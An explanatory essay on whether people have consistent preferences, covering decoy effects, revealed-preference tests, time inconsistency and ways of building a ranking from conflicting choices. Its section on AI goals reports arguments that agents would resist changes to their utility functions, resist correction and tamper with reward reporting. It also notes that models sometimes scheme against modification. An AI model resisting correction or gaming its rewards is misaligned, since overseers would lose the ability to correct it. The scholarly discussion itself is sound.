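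Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982. They asked 153 students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a camera film and a television set, with and without such a decoy among the options. On average, the decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by about 9 percentage points.

The decoy effect conflicts with a single fixed ranking, and also with rankings that differ between travellers or change from day to day. Anyone who picks the first hotel out of three ranks it above the cheap one, so with the same ranking they would also pick it if only those two were offered. Adding a hotel therefore cannot increase the share who choose the first one. Varying rankings could still explain much of the data on cycles. A fixed ranking could explain the decoy effect if the decoy conveyed information, as the offer of cocaine did in Sen's example. Seeing a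 second expensive hotel might convince Marta that 120 euros is a normal price for good quality.

The attraction effect is much less reliable for products as people usually encounter them. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported 38 studies and concluded that the effect may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster with a durability of 7.2. It typically did not occur when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. Chance alone would be expected to produce two or three successes at the usual threshold of significance, so the effect probably occurs under some conditions, but not in shopping generally.

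Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option is better than the decoy in every respect, and having no firm preference between the two main options. Evidence from an online diamond retailer supports the first condition. Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner (2020) estimated that shoppers usually overlooked such comparisons, but that a diamond became much more likely to sell when they noticed it was better than another in every respect. The second condition matters more for the idea of a fixed ranking. If it is correct, a decoy sways Marta's choice between the hotels only if she had no firm preference between them.

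### Testing purchases against a single ranking

Experiments on reversals are designed to find situations in which people contradict themselves. Economists also examine long series of ordinary choices to see how closely they fit a single ranking. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two budgets, restated here with fruit. On Monday apples cost 1 euro and oranges 2 euros, and Jonas buys one apple and two oranges for 5 euros. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys two apples and one orange, again for 5 euros.

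On Monday, Jonas could have bought Tuesday's fruit for 4 euros and had a euro left for more. If he always prefers more fruit to less, his Monday purchase implies that he strictly prefers one apple and two oranges to two apples and one orange. But on Tuesday, Monday's fruit would have cost only 4 euros, so the same reasoning implies the opposite preference. No ranking that always favours more fruit fits both purchases.

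The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this test to longer chains. Buying bundle A implies that the shopper considers it at least as good as any bundle that would have cost no more at the time. If a chain of such purchases leads from A to B, GARP rules out buying B when A would have cost less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases passes this kind of test exactly when some utility function explains all of it. This function can always be chosen to be continuous and increasing, with each additional unit of a good adding no more utility than the one before.

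Many people fail the test at some point, so economists also measure how badly they fail. A common score, also due to Afriat, is the largest fraction of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. A perfect score is 1. Jonas spent 5 euros when the other bundle cost 4. If we count only alternatives that cost less than 80 per cent of what he spent, neither purchase contradicts the other, so his score is 0.8.

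Lanier and colleagues measure the same failure by how much money a trader could extract. On Monday the trader buys the fruit Jonas will want on Tuesday for 4 euros and sells him what he wants that day for 5. On Tuesday she buys back Monday's fruit and sells him Tuesday's, again earning 1 euro, so she ends with 2 euros and no fruit left over. They prove that the most a trader can extract this way equals the least the consumer could have overspent under any well-behaved utility function, when his utility is added up across purchases. This standard is stricter than GARP. Suppose Marta buys one loaf when bread costs 1 euro and two loaves when it costs 2 euros, because she has guests that day. She passes GARP, but a trader who bought two loaves at 1 euro each and one at 2 euros, and sold Marta hers at the prices she paid, would earn 1 euro. The trader's profit does not show that Marta lacks a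 ranking of bundles.

A test with only two budgets is easy to pass. If Jonas divided his 5 euros between apples and oranges at random each day, he would contradict himself only one time in nine. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman therefore used 25 budgets in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), which makes 300 pairs that can conflict. The 1,182 participants, adults from a panel of Dutch households, divided each budget between two accounts at varying rates of exchange, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. Their average score was 0.88, so their budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove every contradiction. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This suggests that the score measures more than skill at a computer task, though it doesn't prove that consistency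 makes people richer.

Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) found a similar pattern in the supermarket purchases of 494 households. About four-fifths violated GARP at some point, but a trader exploiting a typical violation would have gained only about 6 per cent of the money spent.

These scores are evidence of considerable consistency. But all 25 decisions in the Dutch experiment used the same screen and the same question, so people could be perfectly consistent there and still choose differently under another wording. People can also earn a perfect score by following a simple rule. Someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts behaves as if he were maximising the smaller amount, whether or not he has thought about risk.

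In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for products while largely preserving how they rank them. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more. For a cordless keyboard, the top fifth offered $56 on average and the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a much smaller effect when they repeated a related experiment in 2014, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

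### Constructed, discovered or noisy

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for reversals. Slovic argues that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, using whatever the question makes prominent. Plott, whose attempt to make the reversals disappear had failed, later proposed that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. On the third view, preferences are already stable and people report them with random errors. The three views make different predictions:

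| View | Asking the same question again | Asking by another method | Practising with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Similar answers if the context is the same | Answers shift in a predictable direction | Answers follow the cues that practice provides |
| Discovered | Answers may change at first, then settle | Answers differ at first, then agree | Answers approach the same ranking whatever the cues |
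| Stable with noise | Answers vary at random | The same preference, with more or fewer errors | Errors may shrink, but the preference stays the same |

The lopsided figures for preference reversals are compatible with the third view, because random errors need not produce reversals in both directions equally often. Suppose 90 per cent of people really prefer the long shot, and everyone makes a mistake in a third of their choices and a tenth of their price comparisons. Then 37 per cent of choices favour the safe bet, and in 75 per cent of those cases the person prices the long shot higher. When people choose the long shot, they price the safe bet higher in 14 per cent of cases. Grether and Plott's figures for people they paid according to their decisions were 36, 70 and 13 per cent.

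The same explanation fits the flat-fee group less well. In that group, 49 per cent chose the safe bet but only about a quarter gave it the higher price, so the explanation works only if their choices were close to coin tosses. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked people the same questions repeatedly and found that they were fairly regular in both their choices and their valuations, but that the two tasks seemed to involve very different ways of thinking. This counts against noise as the whole explanation. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of the method of answering and random choice, which seems more plausible than either alone.

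The best support for Plott's hypothesis comes from market experiments. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets by bidding in auctions with immediate feedback. After five rounds of one type of auction, the bids generally agreed with people's choices, and the remaining reversals no longer favoured one direction.

Bidders in a repeated auction see what others are willing to pay, and may simply move their bids towards the market price. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this possibility in 2003 and found some evidence for it. In a later experiment by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer, market experience removed the usual preference reversal but produced one in the opposite direction. If people were only discovering what they already wanted, this new reversal should not have appeared. Markets can therefore make people more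 consistent without necessarily revealing a ranking they already had.

Experience does not eliminate framing effects either. Financial advisers at a trade union and leaders at a hospital still respond to the wording when the risky choice comes from their own line of work. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, the effect was smaller among the 6,946 people who already knew the disease problem, but the reduction was less than a quarter of the overall effect. Neither finding directly tests Plott's hypothesis, since the advisers may never have received feedback on such decisions, and recognising a problem is a weak form of practice. Age may help more. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry found in 2001 that seven-year-olds often violated GARP when choosing between snacks, while eleven-year-olds did about as well as university students.

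### What a reversal refutes

If Marta prefers the certain programme when she reads about lives saved, and the gamble when she reads about deaths, no context-free ranking of the two programmes contains both preferences. She may still have stable values, such as always wanting fewer people to die and always preferring a smaller risk of disaster, without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. The wording would then affect only choices in which her values conflict. Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two decisions fits this account, since everyone chose the better combination once they could see that it was better in every case.

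Gaps in her preferences would have a similar effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, Plott's hypothesis implies that she can resolve such a gap in exactly one way, while Slovic's suggests that she can resolve it in several. If Slovic is right about the two programmes, neither of her answers expresses a preference she already had, and it isn't obvious that she has contradicted herself. Requiring that rewording never change a choice assumes that her preferences are complete.

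The experiments also provide little evidence about how common reversals are in everyday life. Most use unfamiliar options that the experimenters chose because they are hard to compare, and many involve no real consequences. Rachev and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no effect of framing on whether people follow health recommendations, and they suspect that wording matters much less when a decision has tangible results. But preference reversals still occurred when experimenters used real payments, so the absence of consequences cannot explain every effect.

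Even a researcher who assumes that stable preferences exist must decide which of two conflicting answers expresses them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: documenting specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task that has an objectively best answer. In experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different decisions as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about the participants' real attitudes to risk.

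## Preferences that change over time

A person's answer to the same question can change from one month to the next. Suppose Marta is planning a trip. In August she prefers Greece to Norway, but by the following spring she prefers Norway. She may have learned something about the trip, the trip may look different now that it is close, or she may no longer care much about sunshine.

People can learn new facts without changing how they rank outcomes. If Marta books a trip to Norway because she now thinks a ferry strike is likely, her probabilities have changed, but she values each outcome as much as before.

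### Rewards that come closer

People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this with the hyperbolic formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose Marta's k is 1 per day, and she can have either 50 euros on one day or 60 euros the day after.

| Days until the first payment | Value of 50 | Value of 60 a day later |
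|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.61 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0 | 50.00 | 30.00 |

Suppose someone can have 50 euros on a given day or 60 euros the day after. A month ahead, she prefers to wait for the 60 euros. Four days ahead she is indifferent, and on the day itself she takes the 50. She switches because the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the 31st reduces it by only about 3 per cent. If every day of waiting reduced the value by the same proportion, as in exponential discounting, she would never switch. At 10 per cent a day, for example, the 60 euros would always be worth 8 per cent more to her than the 50.

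A k of 1 is extreme. With a k of 0.2 or less, Marta would never choose the 50 euros over the 60. Any positive k still produces a reversal for some pair of sums. If k is 0.1, for example, she prefers 50 euros today to 54 tomorrow, but prefers 54 euros in 31 days to 50 in 30.

Whether her ranking has changed depends on how we describe the outcomes. If they are "50 euros now" and "60 euros in a day", she ranks them the same way every day. If they are "50 euros on 1 June" and "60 euros on 2 June", her ranking reverses on 28 May. The second description matters more for planning because the payment dates are fixed.

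Most evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from asking people about near and distant payments on the same day, which does not show that they will later change their minds. In *Time Consistency* (2015), Yoram Halevy also asked the same people again as the payments approached. At least half chose consistently over time, but a quarter of these had treated near and distant payments differently when asked about both at once. About half of those who changed their minds had treated the two kinds of payment alike. Impatience about the present is therefore only part of why people abandon their earlier choices.

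### The planner who will not follow the plan

A dealer can exploit the reversal. Suppose Marta is due to receive 50 euros on 1 June. Thirty days earlier, the dealer offers her 60 euros on 2 June instead, for a fee of 20 cents, and she accepts. On 1 June he offers her 31 euros for her claim to the 60. The claim is worth only 30 to her that day, so she accepts again. She ends up with 30.80 euros instead of 50, even though her preferences contain no cycle on either day.

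She could protect herself by predicting the second trade and refusing the first. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, examined this problem, in which a person will not follow tomorrow the plan he thinks best today. Strotz suggested that he either bind himself to that plan or, if he cannot, choose the best plan that he will carry out. Without further assumptions, only exponential discounting guarantees that he will never want to revise the plan.

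Suppose Jonas discounts like Marta and has a voucher worth 24 euros today, 45 tomorrow or 75 the day after. Today he values these at 24, 22.5 and 25, so he prefers to wait two days. But tomorrow he will value the 45 euros at 45 and the 75 euros at 75/2 = 37.5, so he will take the 45.

- If he does not foresee this, he waits, intending to get 75 euros, and gets 45.
- If he foresees it but cannot bind himself, he takes 24 euros today, because waiting really means getting 45 tomorrow.
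- If someone can lock the voucher away for two days, he will pay up to 1 euro for the service and get 75.

Jonas ends up with the least money if he has only foresight. Taking the 24 euros is right by his standards today, because he values 24 euros now more than 45 tomorrow. But on any later day, he would wish he had waited.

### Do tastes change at all?

Discounting changes how much Marta values a reward at a given time, but she wants money throughout. In the last kind of change, people stop wanting something for its own sake or begin to want something new. Some economists have tried to explain behavior without assuming that this happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker claimed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the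 same for everyone.

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) models people as wanting basic goods, such as the enjoyment of music, which they produce from purchases, time and skill. What people buy can change even if their preferences for these basic goods don't. Suppose an hour of television gives Jonas 2 units of enjoyment, and an hour of opera gives him 1 unit as a novice but 3 once he has heard enough of it. If he always wants as much enjoyment as possible, he might start by watching television and later switch to opera. His ranking of amounts of enjoyment stays the same, but he has learned to get more out of an hour of opera.

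In a short critique of Stigler and Becker, also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Callahan (2001) objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that ordinary speech does not distinguish between ice cream and what people get from it. But this reply makes their claim hard to test. If we can attribute any change in behaviour to an unobserved change in skill or cost, no behaviour can show that a basic want has changed, just as no behaviour can be inconsistent if we describe outcomes as complete histories.

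The claim is more defensible as a rule of method. "Her tastes changed" explains every purchase equally well, so it makes sense to look first for changes in prices, income or experience. The rule helps much less with a case from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). For years, Blandine wanted to be a musician and placed enormous value on the emotional side of life. She no longer values that side of life and wants to study physics. The simplest explanation is that she has come to care about something else. We could instead say that she has always wanted a fulfilling life and that physics now fulfils her more, but that doesn't explain why music no longer fulfils her.

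### Wants that follow the options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined people who come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form unintentionally, as a way of reducing frustration, so he distinguished them from preferences that result from learning or from deliberate attempts to shape one's own character.

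Suppose Jonas cannot afford to travel and comes to prefer staying at home. If he then inherits some money and soon wants to visit Greece, his earlier preference was probably adaptive. If he instead preferred home because he had tried travelling and found it tiring, the inheritance would be less likely to change his mind. This test is imperfect, because an adaptive preference may become a habit and outlast the shortage that caused it.

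An adaptive preference can be consistent while it lasts, but it causes problems when used to judge whether a person's range of options should grow. Before the inheritance, Jonas ranks home first, so by his own ranking a cheap flight to Greece would not make him better off. A government that looked only at his preferences would conclude that his poverty did not limit him. Elster used this point against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies the wants people happen to have.

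### Experiences that change a person's values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description could, and also change what they care about most. One of her examples is a person who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but they are judging as vampires, and the person doesn't know what being one would be like. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

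Paul concludes that a person can't make such a choice in the standard way, because she can't assign a utility to an outcome she can't imagine. One reply is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If Marta thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would value being a parent at 10 and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at −5, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Paul objects that Marta would have to take these probabilities from what happened to other people, so the decision would not really be her own. Paul suggests choosing partly by whether one wants to discover what the new life and values would be like.

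The reply seems to deal well enough with ignorance, since people rely on others' experience all the time. But it leaves open whether a person should decide by their present values or their future ones. Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, describes friends who came to value time with their new child more than time with their friends. If he expects the same change, his present and future values may support different choices, even if he knows exactly what both will be.

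### Combining the selves

Deciding only by one's future values has odd results. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, which hardly seems a good reason to conceive now. In another example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above the novel's own level. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had chosen otherwise.

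Pettigrew proposes that people combine the utilities of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average, and choose the option with the highest expected value on the combined scale. He applies this to Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or join the police. Police work would frustrate her now, because she wants to make more of her own decisions than the job allows. If she joined, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

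Suppose Aneri now rates conservation 9 and the police 4, but would rate the police 10 after joining. Let w be the weight on her present values and 1 − w the weight on her future values. If she chooses conservation, her values don't change, so conservation scores 9 whatever w is. Joining the police scores 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w. With equal weights this is 7, so she should choose conservation. Joining the police would score higher only if w were less than one sixth.

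The main difficulty is that this calculation needs a common scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and unit of each self's scale arbitrary, for the same reason that we can't use it to determine whether Marta likes Norway more than Jonas does. Doubling the future police officer's numbers changes none of that self's preferences, but it raises the score for joining the police to (4 + 20)/2 = 12, which is higher than the score for conservation. The advice therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

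Pettigrew examines several ways to set the scale. One is to assign 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But suppose Jonas is passionate about his career at thirty and finds everything about equally pleasant at seventy. The rule would make the small difference between his best and worst outcomes at seventy count as much as the far larger difference at thirty. We could correct this if we knew how strongly each self cared, but we cannot learn that from preferences alone.

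Even with a common scale, Aneri has to choose the weights, and no choice is neutral. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park at ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then, so it seems right to give his older self the most weight. Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. It is much less obvious that Fernando's older self should get the most weight. If the weights have to vary from case to case, they reflect a further judgment about which values deserve respect, and that judgment may also change over a lifetime.

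### Why an agent might protect its utility function

A computer program that could rewrite its own code might have much more control over its future preferences than people have over theirs. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by how well the expected results score on its present function. If it replaces that function, its later actions will serve the new one and usually do less for the old one, so the replacement scores badly and the agent avoids it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books and then destroys what it originally valued.

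Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its intermediate goals as it learns. He and Omohundro also list exceptions. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that take more resources to store than they are likely to be worth. It might adopt a desire for revenge that would be harmful to act on, and reveal it to deter attackers. And it might have preferences about its own goals, like Pettigrew's Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more.

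Whether an agent would change its own utility function depends largely on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agent designs, using the example of a chess program that earns rewards for winning and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the program discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, so that a constant utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that it averages 0.5 per step if it plays well and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess.

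| Design | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the future by whatever function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Judges by its present function, but assumes it will go on playing as now | 5 | 5 |
| Judges by its present function and predicts how it will really play | 5 | 1 |

The first design makes the replacement, the second is indifferent and might make it by accident, and only the third has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent of the third design starts out choosing optimally, any changes it makes to itself are harmless as judged by its original utility function. The result does not cover other ways of cheating, such as altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

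Omohundro's conclusion therefore requires an agent that already has a utility function, predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour, and judges the results by the function it has now. The function must also value the same events in the same way as time passes, which Everitt and colleagues ensure by using exponential discounting. Marta's hyperbolic formula would instead give her a reason to change her future preferences. A month ahead, she wants the 60 euros on 2 June, but she knows that under the same formula she will take the 50 on 1 June. If she could, she would replace the formula so that she would wait for the 60.

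Where the premises hold, the result can be unwelcome. An agent given the wrong function will resist correction, and one meant to learn its values gradually by updating its function has a reason to switch the learning off. Designers could instead build in a rule for changing preferences. In *Preference framework*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for a fixed algorithm that determines what an agent prefers and that may update those preferences or switch between them, for instance when someone presses a button. Whether the agent would interfere with the button depends on the details of the algorithm.

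### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it doesn't have to take the means to achieve it. If Marta stops wanting to learn Greek, she is not irrational for missing the next lesson.

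This may be right about what rationality forbids, but much of Omohundro's prediction still holds. The third design in the table won't replace its function, because its present function gives the replacement a low score, whether or not the change would be irrational. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow argues that if we picked an agent's desires at random, rational choice would favour preserving them. But Gallow found no similar tendency towards several other goals on Bostrom's list, and considers the case for catastrophe weak at best.

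### Must a capable mind have fixed goals?

These arguments start from an agent that already has a fixed goal. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why a highly capable mind should be built that way. In the usual picture, he says, the mind has a "wrapper", an outer layer that holds one unchanging goal and directs all the mind's other abilities towards it. Those abilities may involve many temporary goals, and people reason, invent and plan while continually revising their goals, so capability alone does not seem to require a wrapper. Omohundro's argument explains why a wrapper would preserve itself once it exists, but not how it comes to exist.

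Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* suggests one way something like a fixed ranking could develop. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve great things, and someone upset by various kinds of damage to nature may become an environmentalist. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare.

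The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. A person who values both kindness and keeping promises can treat both as ways of promoting welfare, and in most cases their choices stay the same. But when breaking a promise would do slightly more good, promoting welfare conflicts with the original value of keeping promises. An agent that judged every change by its present values would reject the new value at that point, unless it also valued simplicity for its own sake. Ngo thinks that early human-level AI systems may be more conservative than people, partly because they have less need to save space by simplifying.

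Ngo worries that an AI system that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might merge these into a desire for power. But the same process could merge human morality and cooperation into benevolence. He also describes the reverse process, in which values become narrower. If developers further trained a system that wanted resources in settings where money was the only resource, it might end up wanting only money. The account is a sketch, and Ngo notes that people rarely feel the urge to make their taste in food more systematic. It gives a reason to expect some values to become more coherent, but it doesn't imply that all of them end up in one utility function.

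In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon questions whether minds can only grow into "VNM-agents", entities that always maximise the expected value of a fixed utility function. People and language models sometimes act like VNM-agents, for example when a model schemes to prevent changes to itself. They could be doing so because any sufficiently intelligent mind converges on this behaviour, or because they are imitating a simple theory that people happened to discover first. If agents that believe in the theory become better at following it, their belief will partly make it true, and the same might happen with a different theory.

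Salamon's tentative example of another stable form is an economy, which has no fixed utility function but gets better over time at producing what people want. An economy can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose one investor has 60 million euros and wants to build a park on a piece of land, while another has 40 million and wants to build a car park there. The park wins. But if a flood is possible and the first investor spends 30 million on flood defences, the car park wins by 40 million to 30, even if no flood comes. Salamon knows of no theory that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders, but she also knows of none that explains how a VNM-agent would keep new goals from taking over parts of its own mind.

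In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that many kinds of wants could be stable, including wants about what sort of person to be. But he expects agents that care only about the distant future to outcompete the rest, other things being equal, because they devote everything to influencing it. Salamon replies that such agents might do best by creating minds that want other things. For example, an agent whose only goal was to map one branch of mathematics might need results from other branches. Constant supervision takes a lot of resources, so the agent could get those results more efficiently from researchers who simply enjoyed mathematics.

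## Building one ranking out of inconsistent choices

People may choose differently when a question is reworded or asked again months later. Some researchers still need a single ranking, for instance to judge whether a policy makes someone better off or to train an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The several ways to build one differ mainly in how they handle conflicting choices.

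| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-utility model | How often a person chooses each option over each other one | A utility for every option | Utilities are stable, and errors follow a known pattern |
| Hodge decomposition | The strength of each pairwise preference | A utility for every option, and a measure of the misfit | All the strengths are on one scale |
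| Unambiguous choice | Choices from many menus, in varied conditions | A ranking with gaps | An option the person never passes over for another is the better one |
| Synthesis of partial preferences | Separate preferences with strengths, including preferences about preferences | A utility for every outcome | Someone can find these preferences in the person's thinking and measure them |

### Random-utility models

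In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the perceived value of a thing varies from moment to moment around a fixed average. Suppose Jonas is choosing between flats A and B. Each time, he perceives a flat's true utility plus an error, and picks whichever flat looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2)),

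where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula that gives nearly the same probabilities once the units are adjusted:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If two options have equal utility, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a wider gap brings the probability of choosing the better one closer to certainty. If Jonas chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If he chooses B over C 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is about 0.85. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the model predicts odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, or a probability of about 90 per cent.

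To fit the model, a researcher looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Since these utilities never change, the researcher has to treat every inconsistency as noise. Suppose Jonas chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90 per cent of the time. The best fit gives all three flats the same utility and predicts that he chooses at random, although his choices are quite regular. The model also fits Tversky's data poorly. Under the model, his first participant's choices between neighbouring gambles imply odds of about 385 to 1 in favour of a over e, but the participant chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time.

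A model that ignores wording also treats its effects as noise. Across both wordings of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, about 47 per cent of students chose the certain programme, so such a model would assign the two programmes almost equal utility. A researcher could add a term for the wording, but would then have to decide which wording, if either, shows what the students wanted.

Researchers who train AI systems on human comparisons often use models of this kind. Knox (2023) points out that nearly all recent work on learning from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour assumes that people tend to prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot fails to reach its goal in two clips but ends one of them a single step away. People may reliably prefer that clip because of what will probably happen next. Under the model, their preference must be either an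 error or a sign that they value being near the goal for its own sake.

### Measuring the cycle

An alternative is to measure the inconsistency before deciding what caused it. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry that splits a set of pairwise comparisons into a part that some utility function explains and a cyclic part that none can.

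Suppose Jonas says how strongly he prefers each flat: A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 1. Differences between utilities would cancel out around this loop, because

(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

His margins add up to 6 instead. The method chooses the utilities whose differences come closest to his margins, measured by the sum of squared errors. This spreads the surplus of 6 evenly over the three comparisons.

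| Comparison | Stated margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The utilities that produce the consistent part are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. When someone has compared every pair equally often, you can calculate an option's utility by adding up its margins and dividing by the number of options. A beats B by 4 and loses to C by 1, so its utility is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

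The fitted ranking is A, C, B, which reverses two of Jonas's three preferences, B over C and C over A. The ranking A, B, C would reverse only his mild preference for C over A, but it fits the margins slightly less well. The squared errors of the best fit add up to 12, while any utilities in the order A, B, C give a total of more than 13.5. Another method is to choose the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences. For Jonas this produces a three-way tie, since reversing any one preference breaks the cycle. Finding such a ranking can also take an impractical amount of computation when the list of options is long.

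The squares of the stated margins add up to 18, so the cyclic part accounts for two-thirds of the total. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of this part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and by that standard Jonas's ranking is not very reliable. They don't assume that cycles come from errors, and they point out that even one person can produce a cycle by judging options on several criteria, as Jonas did.

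A ranking can still be partly reliable when the cyclic part of the choices is large. In one example, many gourmets compare foods. Their preferences may be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The order of the groups is then reliable, but the order within each group is not. When some pairs have never been compared, a long chain of options can also form a cycle even though no three of them conflict. The method measures these long cycles separately because they cast doubt on comparisons between distant options too.

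All of this depends on the size of the margins. If Jonas had said only which flat he preferred in each pair, every margin would be 1 and every fitted utility 0. Jiang and colleagues list several ways to calculate margins from ratings, including differences, ratios and the share of people who prefer each option. A researcher has to pick one, and the choice can change the result.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

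*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a ranking rule that doesn't require measuring strengths. The rule counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule may leave the pair unranked.

In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss the experiment as a typical case of inconsistent choice.

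Suppose Marta would give both answers, depending on the question. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the mug is better for her than $2, and $10 is better than the mug, because she would choose the same way in both settings. But for any sum between $3.12 and $7.12, such as $5, she would take the money in one setting and keep the mug in the other, so the rule does not rank them.

The rule also breaks cycles, provided that the person's choices cover enough menus. Suppose that, when offered two flats at a time, Jonas picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If he is offered all three, he has to pick one. If he picks A, he has chosen it when C was available, so C no longer counts as better than A. The same reasoning works if he picks B or C. In the case where he picks A, the rule still ranks A above B and B above C, but gives no verdict on A and C. These verdicts contain no cycle, but they are not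 transitive. Even a set of several utility functions cannot represent them exactly, because functions that all put A above B and B above C would also put A above C.

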